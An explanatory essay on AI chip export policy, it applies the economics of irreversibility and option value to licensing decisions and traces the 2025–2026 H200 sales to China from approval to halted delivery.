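# Reversibility in AI compute policy when the timing of advanced AI is uncertain

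## What is compute policy, and what does it mean to undo a decision?

Compute policy is the measures governments use to influence who gets the hardware that artificial intelligence (AI) runs on, how much they get and what they may do with it. This hardware, called "compute", is mainly specialised chips in data centres that developers use to train AI systems and later run them for users. Some governments subsidise chips for their own universities and firms. Since 2022, the United States has also controlled exports of AI chips, the memory that goes into them and the machines that make them, to restrict what foreign buyers, especially those in China, can obtain.

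AI developers need compute, data and algorithms. Anyone with a copy of the data or algorithms can pass it on, but compute comes from chips, which are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a study from the AI policy research centre GovAI, bases its case for governing AI through hardware largely on that difference. Training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of chips, which nobody can buy or run unnoticed. Sellers can choose which customers to supply. Officials can count chips and measure their performance, and very few companies can make them.

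The number of chips matters as well as their quality. *How AI Chips Are Made* (Grunewald and Phenicie) cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in the computing used for training came from using more chips, 27% from using better ones and 33% from training for longer. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on an estimated 10,000 chips, and reportedly used 25,000 chips of a newer type for GPT-4 three years later. A government that limits the number and quality of chips a country can buy therefore acts on the sources of about two-thirds of that growth, although a developer short of chips can make up some of the difference by training for longer.

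### From machine to data centre

Engineers at a firm such as Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips, spend a year or more designing a chip, then send the finished layout to a factory, or fab. As Grunewald and Phenicie describe the process, one machine coats a disc of silicon (a wafer) with a light-sensitive chemical, a lithography machine shines ultraviolet light onto it through a patterned mask, and other machines etch away the material that the pattern leaves bare and deposit new layers. The fab repeats this cycle, through hundreds of steps, until the wafer carries finished circuits. A handful of companies build these chipmaking machines. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the export controls from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States among the leaders.

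The processor also needs a fast supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a stack of memory chips with vertical wiring running through them, placed right beside the processor. CSIS compares ordinary memory to a single-storey warehouse across town from a factory, and HBM to an automated multi-storey warehouse on the site. Modern HBM delivers about 3,350 gigabytes a second, compared with about 25 for ordinary memory. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make HBM at scale.

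Processor and memory then have to be joined on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a stage called advanced packaging. One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips combines two processor dies with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC sends even the dies it makes in Arizona to Taiwan for this step. A shortage at any stage holds up the whole product. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, packaging capacity ran short in late 2024 and early 2025, and then memory became the bottleneck. Epoch AI expects the memory bottleneck to last through 2027. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of what the four leading American designers spent on chip components.

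Finally, manufacturers mount the packaged chips on boards, the boards in servers and the servers in data-centre racks. The owner may train its own models there or rent out time on the machines over the internet. Renters can be in a different country from the chips, so a company in Beijing can train a model on chips in Malaysia without importing them. A government that wants to limit another country's compute can therefore control the tools, the memory, the finished chips or remote use, and the United States now controls each of these to some extent.

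### Licences and rules

The main instrument of compute policy is the export licence, a government permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, oversees exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, including AI chips. BIS keeps a list of controlled items and another, the Entity List, of foreign organisations that can receive such items only under licence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS also controls certain goods made abroad if the maker relied on American technology, software or equipment, and in 2024 it used this power to cover South Korean memory firms operating in China.

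*Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) export regulations that governs licensing, allows the Departments of Defense, Energy and State to review any licence application. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and BIS treats silence as consent. If the agencies disagree, the case goes through a series of committees and can reach the President. BIS must settle every application or refer it to the President within 90 days, though several kinds of delay, such as a check on the buyer, don't count towards that limit. A licence normally lasts four years and covers a fixed quantity and value of goods. An applicant's chances depend heavily on the standard of review. Under a "presumption of denial" they should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review" officials weigh each application on its merits.

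BIS imposed its first broad controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools for China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with modified chips that fell just under the limits, and in October 2023 BIS rewrote the limits to cover them. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to HBM and more types of tool. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for worldwide licensing. The Trump administration announced its repeal in May 2025. On 15 January 2026 BIS moved applications to sell China the Nvidia H200, and chips of similar or lower performance, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Nvidia's most advanced chips were still off limits in November 2026 (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). That month BIS extended its controls to data centres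 abroad that serve Chinese companies remotely.

The January 2026 change came with conditions, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An exporter must certify that its shipments of a chip to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, that they will not delay any American order, and that the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment before it leaves.

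### Legal and material reversal

In about four years, the US government tightened its controls several times, dropped one large rule and relaxed another. Whether this shows that the decisions are easy to undo depends on what "undo" means.

Undoing a decision can mean legal reversal, which is changing or withdrawing the rule or licence, or material reversal, which is undoing what happened in the world while the permission stood. Suppose a town council gives a homeowner a permit to fell an old oak, then withdraws it the next morning. If the tree is still standing, everything is as it was before. If the homeowner has already felled it, the council has achieved a legal reversal, but a material one would require planting a sapling and waiting a century.

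American export law makes legal reversal very easy. The Bureau of Industry and Security may revise, suspend or revoke any licence, in whole or in part, without notice. It can stop a shipment at the port, or order the carrier to unload or return goods already at sea. Until the goods are delivered, a legal reversal is therefore also a material one. After delivery, revoking the licence prevents further shipments but does not bring back the goods already delivered.

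Conditions on the licence are of limited help. Tang and Tran (2026) judge in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the H200 conditions will be hard to audit and enforce once the chips are in China, where owners can redirect them and shell companies can hide who uses them. Nvidia has developed software that can report which country some of its newer chips are in, but says it cannot use the software to switch a chip off.

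Rented compute is easier to take back than hardware that has been sold, because it never leaves the provider's hands. Cloud providers already meter their customers' use for billing and, as Tang and Tran point out, can in principle adjust or cut off access in real time. Ending the service takes away the customer's compute, but not a model the customer has already trained and downloaded. Material reversal is therefore still incomplete, though the customer keeps much less than after a sale.

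Legal reversal can be slow, as the diffusion rule shows. The rule formally took effect in January 2025, and exporters were to start complying with most of it on 15 May. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that on 13 May BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal repeal later. The repeal came eighteen months later, inside the November 2026 rule on remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note to the law firm's clients, says that in the interval companies could not be sure which parts of the old rule still applied. The material reversal was small because the licensing system had hardly begun to operate, which left little to undo apart from any plans buyers had made in expectation of it.

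Decisions on compute differ in how fast they take effect, how fast a government can stop them, and what remains afterward.

In the H200 decision, for example, the change of policy took effect the day BIS published it, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the usual notice, public comment and waiting period. The chips could not be delivered as quickly, because each exporter still had to apply for a licence, wait up to 90 days or longer, and send its chips through a laboratory. Tang and Tran add that delivery dates depend on packaging capacity, which firms book far in advance. Stopping exports is quicker than starting them, since BIS can revoke a licence overnight, but Chinese firms would still have the chips already delivered and the models they had trained on them.

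The remote-access rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the operator will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold equals about 570 chips at the performance ceiling of the January rule. The requirement applied from the day of publication, but according to Morrison Foerster, data centres that already served such customers at that scale have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS chose to allow this period even though access could technically be cut off immediately.

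The last of the three questions also applies to refusals. A government that refuses to sell can change its mind the next year, but by then the buyer may have invested in its own suppliers.

### What officials do not know

How much the remaining effects of a reversed decision matter depends on when AI becomes very capable. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Two forecasters can give very different years without disagreeing, because they may have different levels in mind. One may be dating the first system that can do most office work, and the other transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would rival that of the industrial revolution. A careful forecast also spreads its probability over many years instead of naming one. For an export decision, the important comparison is between the timeline and the working life of the hardware. If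 transformative AI arrives while the chips sold under a licence are still running, the buyer will own them when they matter most. If it arrives decades later, those chips will have been scrapped, and only their indirect effects, such as the experience engineers gained by using them, could still make a difference.

Nobody has a reliable way to say which of these is more likely. An insurer can use long records to estimate how many houses will burn down next year, but there are no such records for a technology that has never existed. Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the outcomes. In compute policy, it extends well beyond the question of dates. The Congressional Research Service reports that some participants in the American debate expect chip sales to keep Chinese firms reliant on American suppliers, while others expect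 the same sales to fill gaps that China cannot yet fill for itself. Tang and Tran find that even the purpose of the controls is unsettled, and could be to cap China's capability, to slow its growth or only to shape the conditions under which it develops.

Governments will learn more over time about AI's progress and the effects of controls. That is a reason to avoid steps now that would be hard to reverse, and economists have worked out what such waiting can be worth. But a government that withholds chips while it waits gives up sales for its own companies and, in the American case, tariff revenue. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the 25% tariff that the White House introduced alongside the H200 decision, aimed at chips that pass through the United States on their way to buyers abroad. How much should a government give up to keep its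 choices open when nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive?

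## Why can waiting be worth more than acting now?

A government that refuses a licence this year can grant it next year, but once the seller has delivered the chips, the government cannot count on getting them back. Economists studying wild land worked out what this kind of asymmetry is worth in the 1970s. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. The usual cost-benefit analysis compared the expected benefits of developing a valley with those of leaving it alone, and favoured whichever was larger. That treats both choices as final, but only development is. A planner who leaves the valley alone can still build there later, when people know more about what it is worth. Arrow and Fisher concluded that good policy will generally restrict an irreversible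 activity to some extent.

### A forest and two periods

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the argument with a planner who can clear a forest for farmland or preserve it, over two periods. Clearing it brings known benefits of D0 in the first period and D1 in the second. Preserving it brings V0 in the first period. In the second period, the forest has a high value, Vhigh, with probability p, perhaps because someone has found useful genetic material in it, and otherwise a low value, Vlow. Farmland is worth more than a low-value forest and less than a high-value one. By the start of the second period, the planner knows which kind of forest this is.

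The planner has three courses to choose from, with these expected values:

- Clear the forest now: D0 + D1
- Preserve it for good: V0 + p × Vhigh + (1 − p) × Vlow
- Wait, then decide: V0 + p × Vhigh + (1 − p) × D1

Waiting differs from permanent preservation only in the last term. If the forest proves to be of low value, a planner who waited can clear it and collect D1 instead of Vlow, so waiting always beats permanent preservation. It does not always beat clearing now, because the planner who waits gets only V0 instead of D0. Quasi-option value is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better immediate commitment, either clearing now or preserving permanently. The planner should wait if it is positive and clear the forest now if it is negative.

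Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, roughly estimated the value of waiting in a real case. Searchers had found a wild perennial relative of corn in a remote mountain range in the Mexican state of Jalisco, and breeders might use it to develop a perennial crop. Ploughing the mountainside earlier would have destroyed the plant before anyone discovered it. Using partly hypothetical figures, Fisher and Hanemann estimated the expected future benefits of developing the land at $3.111 billion and those of preserving it at $0.763 billion. On those figures, a planner who ignored the prospect of learning more would develop the land if the current benefits of development were even slightly larger than those of preservation. But there was some chance that preservation would prove better, and being able to find out before deciding was worth $328 million. Development should therefore go ahead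 only if its current benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

### The licence example

The same reasoning applies to an export licence. The numbers in this example are invented, and serve only to show how the sums work.

A government has to decide whether a company may sell a batch of AI chips abroad. Selling now gains 10, in units that could be hundreds of millions of dollars of profit and tax. The government puts the probability that transformative AI comes soon, meaning while these chips are still running, at 0.15. If it does, the advantage the chips give the buyer does 50 units of harm to the government. Otherwise the chips do no harm. The government can also wait until it knows whether transformative AI will come soon, and sell only if the sale is harmless. By then the chips are older and the buyer wants them less, so the sale gains only 6.

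| Choice | Transformative AI comes soon (0.15) | It does not (0.85) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | 10 − 50 = −40 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Never sell | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, and sell only if harmless | 0 | 6 | 0.85 × 6 = 5.1 |
| Wait, and sell regardless | 6 − 50 = −44 | 6 | −1.5 |

If the government had to either sell now or refuse permanently, it should sell, because 2.5 is more than 0. But waiting is worth 5.1, so the quasi-option value is 5.1 − 2.5 = 2.6. The government should wait even though selling now is good on average, and even though it will probably find out later that it could safely have sold at the start and earned 4 more.

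This conclusion depends on the numbers. Selling now beats waiting if the probability of transformative AI coming soon is below about 9%. Between 9% and 20%, a government that considers only selling now or refusing for good would sell, when it should wait. Above 20%, it would refuse for good, but waiting is still better because the government can sell later if the danger does not appear. The size of the harm matters just as much. If the harm from the chips were 30 instead of 50, selling now would be worth 5.5 and would beat waiting. Selling now would also beat waiting if a delayed sale gained less than about 2.9.

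Estimates of harm and probability can therefore matter more than counting the value of waiting. The OECD describes a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica, in which Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forest was worth to the rest of the world. The OECD sees too little evidence to tell whether this holds generally, and some surveys suggest that people put a high value on the chance to learn before deciding. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) asked 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. The compensation respondents implicitly wanted for giving up a year in which to learn more was over 75% of their average total willingness to pay.

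### Three conditions for a gain from waiting

Quasi-option value arises only if the step is irreversible, its outcome is uncertain, and the decision-maker will get information in time to use it.

Suppose the government could take the chips back as soon as it learned that transformative AI was near, cancelling both the gain and the harm. Selling now would then be worth 0.85 × 10 = 8.5, compared with 5.1 from waiting, so the government would have no reason to wait.

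A government that already knew the outcome would gain nothing by waiting. It would sell the chips today for 10 if they were harmless and refuse to sell them if they were dangerous.

Now suppose that the government will know no more next year than it does today. A late sale would then have an expected value of −1.5, so the government would refuse it and end up with 0, having passed up the 2.5 it could have had at the start. The same happens if the information exists but reaches officials after their last chance to act on it. Information is also worthless if it could not change the decision. If the harm from the chips in the bad case were only 5, the government would gain from selling no matter what it learned, so it should sell at once.

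The case for delay therefore depends on how likely the government is to learn something that would affect its decision. Anyone who proposes waiting a year has to explain what the government could find out in that time, and which findings would lead it to sell or to refuse. Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive is not enough on its own to justify the wait.

### How good must an investment be?

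Firms face the same problem when they build factories. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 after costs. A firm that waits a year and builds only if the price has risen can expect $386, even though it misses the first year's sales.

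The firm holds a real option, which means it can take a costly step later, after learning more, but doesn't have to. The name comes from the stock market, where an option gives its owner the right to buy a share later at a price fixed in advance. Building the factory uses up the option, so the firm should count the option's value as part of the cost of building. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build immediately, because the sales it would lose by waiting would outweigh the benefit of avoiding a mistake.

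In the widget example everything becomes clear after a year. For most investments, news keeps arriving and the uncertainty never ends. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when to act in that situation, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought the result to a wide audience in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. McDonald and Siegel's opening example is a government that plans to build a canal through Everglades National Park. It can pay a cost I at any time, counting the damage to the park, and receive a canal worth V. As news arrives, V moves up and down at random. The government should build only when V reaches a threshold V*:

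V* = b/(b − 1) × I

where b = 1/2 − (r − d)/s² + √[((r − d)/s² − 1/2)² + 2r/s²]

The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which the planner marks down future money. The income forgone by waiting, d, is measured per year as a share of V. For the canal, this income is the benefit people would have had from it during that year. The volatility, s, is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in V, roughly the size of a typical yearly swing.

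While the planner waits, the option to build is worth a × V^b, where a is a constant. At the threshold V*, the option must be worth V* − I, which is what the planner would get by building. The two values must also be rising equally fast there, since otherwise the planner could do better by building a little earlier or later. The value of building rises by one dollar for each dollar added to V, and the option's value does the same at V* only if the option is worth V*/b there. Setting V*/b equal to V* − I gives V* = b/(b − 1) × I.

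With r and d both at 4% and s at 20%, the term (r − d)/s² is zero and 2r/s² is 2. So b = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2, and the threshold is 2I. The government should not build a canal costing $1 billion until it is worth $2 billion. With s at 40%, b falls to about 1.37 and the threshold rises to about 3.7I. With s back at 20%, raising d, the cost of waiting, to 8% lowers the threshold to about 1.4I.

More uncertainty makes an opportunity more valuable but also makes its owner slower to use it. Pindyck sees this in how oil companies behaved in the mid-1980s, when oil prices had fallen and become harder to predict. The companies paid more than ever for land that might contain oil, yet spent less on developing it.

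As in the formula, greater uncertainty should raise the hurdle for an irreversible chip sale, and greater losses from delay should lower it. But the formula doesn't fit chip sales well enough to use directly. A firm can estimate s from past prices, but nobody has a price record for the strategic harm done by exported chips. The main danger is also a sudden event, whereas V drifts gradually. "Wait until the benefits are double the cost" is the answer for one set of numbers, and there is no particular reason to apply it to export licences.

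### Only bad news counts

The threshold depends on s, which measures good and bad surprises together, but only the possible bad surprises are a reason to wait. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) shows that an investor should go ahead only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that the investment will prove to be a mistake multiplied by the size of that mistake. The size of the possible success is not part of this comparison. This result became known as the bad news principle.

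In the licence example, the sale has a 0.15 probability of losing 40, so avoiding that mistake is worth 0.15 × 40 = 6 on average. Waiting loses 4 if the sale turns out to be harmless, an average loss of 0.85 × 4 = 3.4. The difference is 2.6, the same quasi-option value as before.

Suppose instead that a harmless sale gains 30 today or 26 after a delay. Selling now is worth 0.85 × 30 − 0.15 × 40 = 19.5, and waiting is worth 0.85 × 26 = 22.1. Both options are worth much more than before, but waiting is still better by the same 2.6. Raising the harm from 50 to 60 in the original example increases the advantage of waiting from 2.6 to 4.1.

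Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains why possible good news doesn't affect the decision about when to invest. An investor who acts now and one who waits for good news will both collect the profits once it comes, so they differ only in what happens to them before then. A tax or price cap that reduces only very high profits therefore makes a project less valuable without changing when a firm should invest.

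A chip company seeking an export licence today may point out that the foreign market is worth billions. If the market will still be there next year, its value is a reason to sell at some point, but not a reason to sell now rather than later. If the company can show that a year's delay would lose it the market, that does count in favour of selling now.

### Two meanings of option value

Economists have used "option value" for two different quantities, and for some time disagreed about whether the two were the same. Traeger (2013) gives the clearest account of the difference in *What's the Option?*

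The quantity Arrow, Fisher and Henry had in mind is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait. It is the difference between what a government can expect if it waits and learns and what it can expect if it waits and learns nothing. In the licence example, the government that learns can expect 5.1. Selling later without learning anything is worth −1.5, so the government that learns nothing would refuse the sale and get 0. The value of learning is therefore 5.1. Fisher and Hanemann call this a conditional value of information because it depends on the government not having sold already.

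Dixit and Pindyck measure the gain from being able to wait. The best the government can do is 5.1 if it can wait and 2.5 if it must sell now or never, so the gain is 2.6. The OECD uses "quasi-option value" for the difference in value between waiting and the better immediate commitment, which is also 2.6 here. The term has this OECD meaning in the licence example.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two quantities were formally equivalent, which would have let environmental economists borrow freely from the larger literature on investment. Mensink and Requate identified the flaw in his proof in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*. They split Dixit and Pindyck's quantity into the value of learning and the value of postponement by itself, which can be negative. In the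 licence example, postponing without learning reduces the value from 2.5 to 0. Subtracting that loss of 2.5 from the 5.1 value of learning gives Dixit and Pindyck's 2.6. Fisher conceded the point in 2005.

The distinction matters because learning can have positive value even when the government ought to sell immediately. Suppose the probability that transformative AI comes soon is only 0.05. Selling now is worth 7.5, waiting and learning 5.7, and waiting without learning 3.5. Learning is worth 2.2 to a government that waits, but that government is still 1.8 worse off than one that sold at the start. Showing that a delay would produce useful information is therefore not enough to justify the delay.

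The two figures also imply different amounts to spend on learning. With the original numbers, learning is worth 5.1 to a government that is committed to waiting. But a government that could not learn anything would sell now and get 2.5, so it should pay at most 2.6 for a reliable forecast. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) recommends Dixit and Pindyck's quantity for practical work because it can settle the decision without a further correction. Traeger agrees that it is the simpler guide, but thinks the value of learning is more useful for showing the decision-maker's trade-offs.

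A government that has compared selling now with waiting, and has worked out what it would do after each piece of news, has already counted the value of waiting, so neither quantity is an extra benefit to add. Adding 2.6 to the 5.1 for "keeping options open" would count the same value twice.

### What the result rests on

None of these results depends on a dislike of risk. The licence example uses plain averages, in which a loss of 40 counts four times as much as a gain of 10. Suppose there were 100 such licences, each with an independent chance of going wrong. A government that sold each one immediately could expect to gain 10 on 85 of them and lose 40 on the other 15, for a total of 250. One that waited each time could expect to gain 6 on 85 of them, for a total of 510. A government that cared only about the total would wait. Bernanke shows that worse possible outcomes strengthen the case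 for waiting even for an investor who enjoys risk. A cautious government would have a further reason to wait, because waiting to learn avoids the risk of losing 40.

The result also depends on several other assumptions, including that the government can easily reverse a refusal to sell and make the sale later at a modest loss. This may not hold. The OECD points out that climate policy involves two kinds of irreversibility, because money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered and changes to the climate during a delay can't be undone. A refusal to sell chips may likewise have lasting effects, in which case a late sale would be worth less than 6 units.

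The example also assumes that the government learns just by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann call this a very important assumption. It fits their wild corn case, because botanists can study the plant without anyone developing the land, and development would only destroy it. It fits chips less well if the government can learn some things, such as how a buyer will use the chips, only by selling them. The example also leaves out the possibility that a rival supplier fills the order while the government waits.

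Officials in the example agree that the probability is 0.15 and know when they will learn the truth. Real governments have neither advantage. The OECD argues that waiting can still help when nobody knows the probabilities, if the delay reveals something about them.

The choice in the example is also all or nothing, whereas a real licence covers a set quantity. Selling half the chips now and holding back the rest would be worth 3.8, midway between 2.5 and 5.1, so if every chip brings the same gain and the same risk, splitting the sale is never better than the better of the two options. It can be better if the first thousand chips do less harm than the last thousand. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some standard conclusions change when development can be partial. In that case Bernanke's rule applies to each additional chip, and sales should continue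 until the expected regret over selling one more equals the cost of holding it back.

For waiting to be worth more than acting now, the government must also revisit its decision. An agency that refuses a licence "for now" and never reconsiders has in effect refused it permanently. In the example, a permanent refusal is worth 0, less than the 2.5 from selling immediately.

Finally, the government must be unable to undo the harm. If it could recover about 17 of the 50 units after the sale, selling now would be as good as waiting.

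## Can a sale of AI chips be undone?

In the licence example, selling now is better than waiting if the government can later undo more than about 35% of the harm. The expected harm is 0.15 × 50 = 7.5. If the government can undo a share u of that harm and still keep the gain of 10, selling now is worth 2.5 + 7.5u, compared with 5.1 from waiting. Whether the government could undo that much of the harm from a real sale depends on how far the sale has gone when the government changes its mind.

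The best-documented case is the sale of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, which went from a presidential announcement to deliveries and then to an unexplained halt in less than a year.

### Before there is a licence

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow H200 sales to China. The January 2026 rule followed from that announcement, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). At this stage no chips have moved, so the government can stop the sales entirely by changing its policy. Only companies that have already made plans would lose anything.

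Such a change can come quickly, as it did with the H20, an earlier chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the limits then in force. According to a filing by Nvidia (2025), the government told the company on 9 April 2025 that it now needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future". Thirteen weeks later, on 14 July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences (Fortune, 2025). Fortune later described the reversal as part of a trade truce with China.

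Legal reversal can therefore take weeks and go in either direction. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025) put the restriction's cost to Nvidia at $5.5 billion, because it made a product line built for Chinese buyers almost useless. Neither decision affected the H20s that Chinese companies already owned.

### How many chips the rule allows

The January rule caps exports of each chip at half of what American customers have bought up to the date of the application. It measures both amounts in total processing performance, a score for how much calculation a chip can do (Federal Register, 2026).

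*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates the cap at the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s by the end of 2025, and about 85% of them probably went to American customers. The cap is half of those American purchases, or 850,000 chips, plus the equivalent of about 40,000 more for AMD's comparable chip, the MI325X. It should stay near that level because American buyers have moved on to newer chips and their total purchases of H200s have almost stopped growing. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* arrives at about 1 million H200s because it treats all 2 million as American purchases.

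Either figure is large. CNAS expects Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s in 2026, though that number is the average of two very different forecasts. McGuire calculates that a million H200s would raise the compute China installs that year by 250%. The cap also allows nearly as much compute as OpenAI was using worldwide in late 2025.

The cap limits the damage from a mistaken approval only as long as the government keeps to it. CNAS describes the rule as a statement of current policy that the administration can change at any time or exceed in an individual case. If officials approved every type of chip eligible under the rule, instead of just the two that are also subject to the 25% charge, China could buy the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s.

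### Approved, not shipped

According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), a press release of 19 November, Nvidia and AMD applied to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter of the request. The request was far above the cap, but the number approved was within about 1% of the CNAS estimate of the cap, so BIS may have used up nearly the whole allowance between December 2025 and May 2026.

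The records released that day list 879,868 chips and mark the shipments as "approved, not shipped" as of 11 May, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Officials' statements over the year fit with slow deliveries. An export enforcement official told Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). On 14 July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said shipments had begun but "very few" chips had gone, according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters.

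Deliveries then picked up. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. Assuming a price of about $25,000 each, that would be 96,000 chips, or 11% of the number approved. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

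According to the public record at the end of November 2026, a very large number of chips had been approved for sale to China, but far fewer had been delivered. Revoking the licences would be too late for the chips already there, but it would block all the rest, probably more than 700,000, and the sellers would lose those sales.

Several parties can stop a chip between the licence and the delivery. The maker can decline to produce or ship it, as Nvidia did in November. The buyer can cancel, and the Chinese government can keep the goods out. The American government has a last chance to physically stop a shipment because every shipment has to pass through a laboratory in the United States. CNAS suggests that this detour is also meant to let the government collect its 25% as an import tariff, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. BIS can also withdraw a laboratory's approval at any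 time and for any reason. Under the rule in the Federal Register, an exporter using that laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory.

Congress can intervene too, but more slowly. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill requiring licences for certain AI chips (Roll Call, 2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026), the bill would let Congress review chip exports much as it reviews arms sales, and would ban the sale of Blackwell chips to Chinese buyers for at least two years. The committee published the licence records six months after the last approvals in them.

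That delay matters because new information arrived in the meantime. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies, which account for 31% of the total, are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. According to Inquisitr, the Pentagon added some approved buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. The committee's chairman also suspects two firms named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, of being fronts for smuggling, although the risk of diversion was rated "low" in every application. A government can act on such information while the chips are still in a warehouse. The theory of waiting relies on this kind of learning, which here came after approval but before most of the deliveries.

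The government's approval remained in place when Nvidia halted. A normal licence lasts four years, so many of the licences could remain valid into 2030 unless BIS set shorter terms or revokes them. In the previous section's terms, the approval gave the seller and its customers an option to trade. BIS can cancel that option without notice, but until it does, the companies decide when to use it.

### After delivery

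American officials have little control over chips once the buyer has them. They can penalise the seller, refuse further licences, and ask the seller to withhold repairs and software updates. None of these measures switches a chip off, and a stock of chips without support would decline gradually.

Under BIS licensing regulations, a licence obtained through a false or misleading statement is void from the day BIS issued it. If an applicant had misrepresented one of its buyers, every delivery under that licence would become illegal retroactively, but voiding the licence would not bring the chips back.

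Under the same regulations, if BIS later stops requiring a licence for a type of chip, buyers who accepted conditions on earlier shipments are no longer bound by them. A future government could therefore remove the conditions on hundreds of thousands of delivered chips without reviewing any of the original sales. If the next government restored the licence requirement, it would still have to find another way to bind the owners.

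Under those conditions, the seller must give BIS a list of any remote users that are based in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or that are owned by companies based there. A cloud provider that receives the chips must not share the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models trained on them with anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. It must also keep military and intelligence users from accessing those models remotely.

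CNAS considers these safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services, so a firm such as Alibaba is unlikely to report a customer that the state wants it to serve. Civilian and military users are also hard to tell apart. CNAS cites a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that had won multiple AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. McGuire adds that even when a certification looks implausible, the Commerce Department has few ways to prove that the exporter knew it was false.

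In late 2024, researchers found that Huawei had probably used another company, Sophgo, as a front to obtain nearly three million chips made by TSMC. The discovery made it possible to block further orders, but according to CNAS, Sophgo had already bought the chips by then.

### What ageing takes away

Chips lose value even if nobody takes them back. The accounts of large cloud companies show roughly how long they stay in use. In early 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was developing quickly. In the same month Meta raised its own assumption to five and a half years. These are accounting figures, and owners can run machines for longer. If an H200 delivered in September 2026 lasts five years, it will work until 2031, and transformative AI arriving before then would count as "soon" in the licence example.

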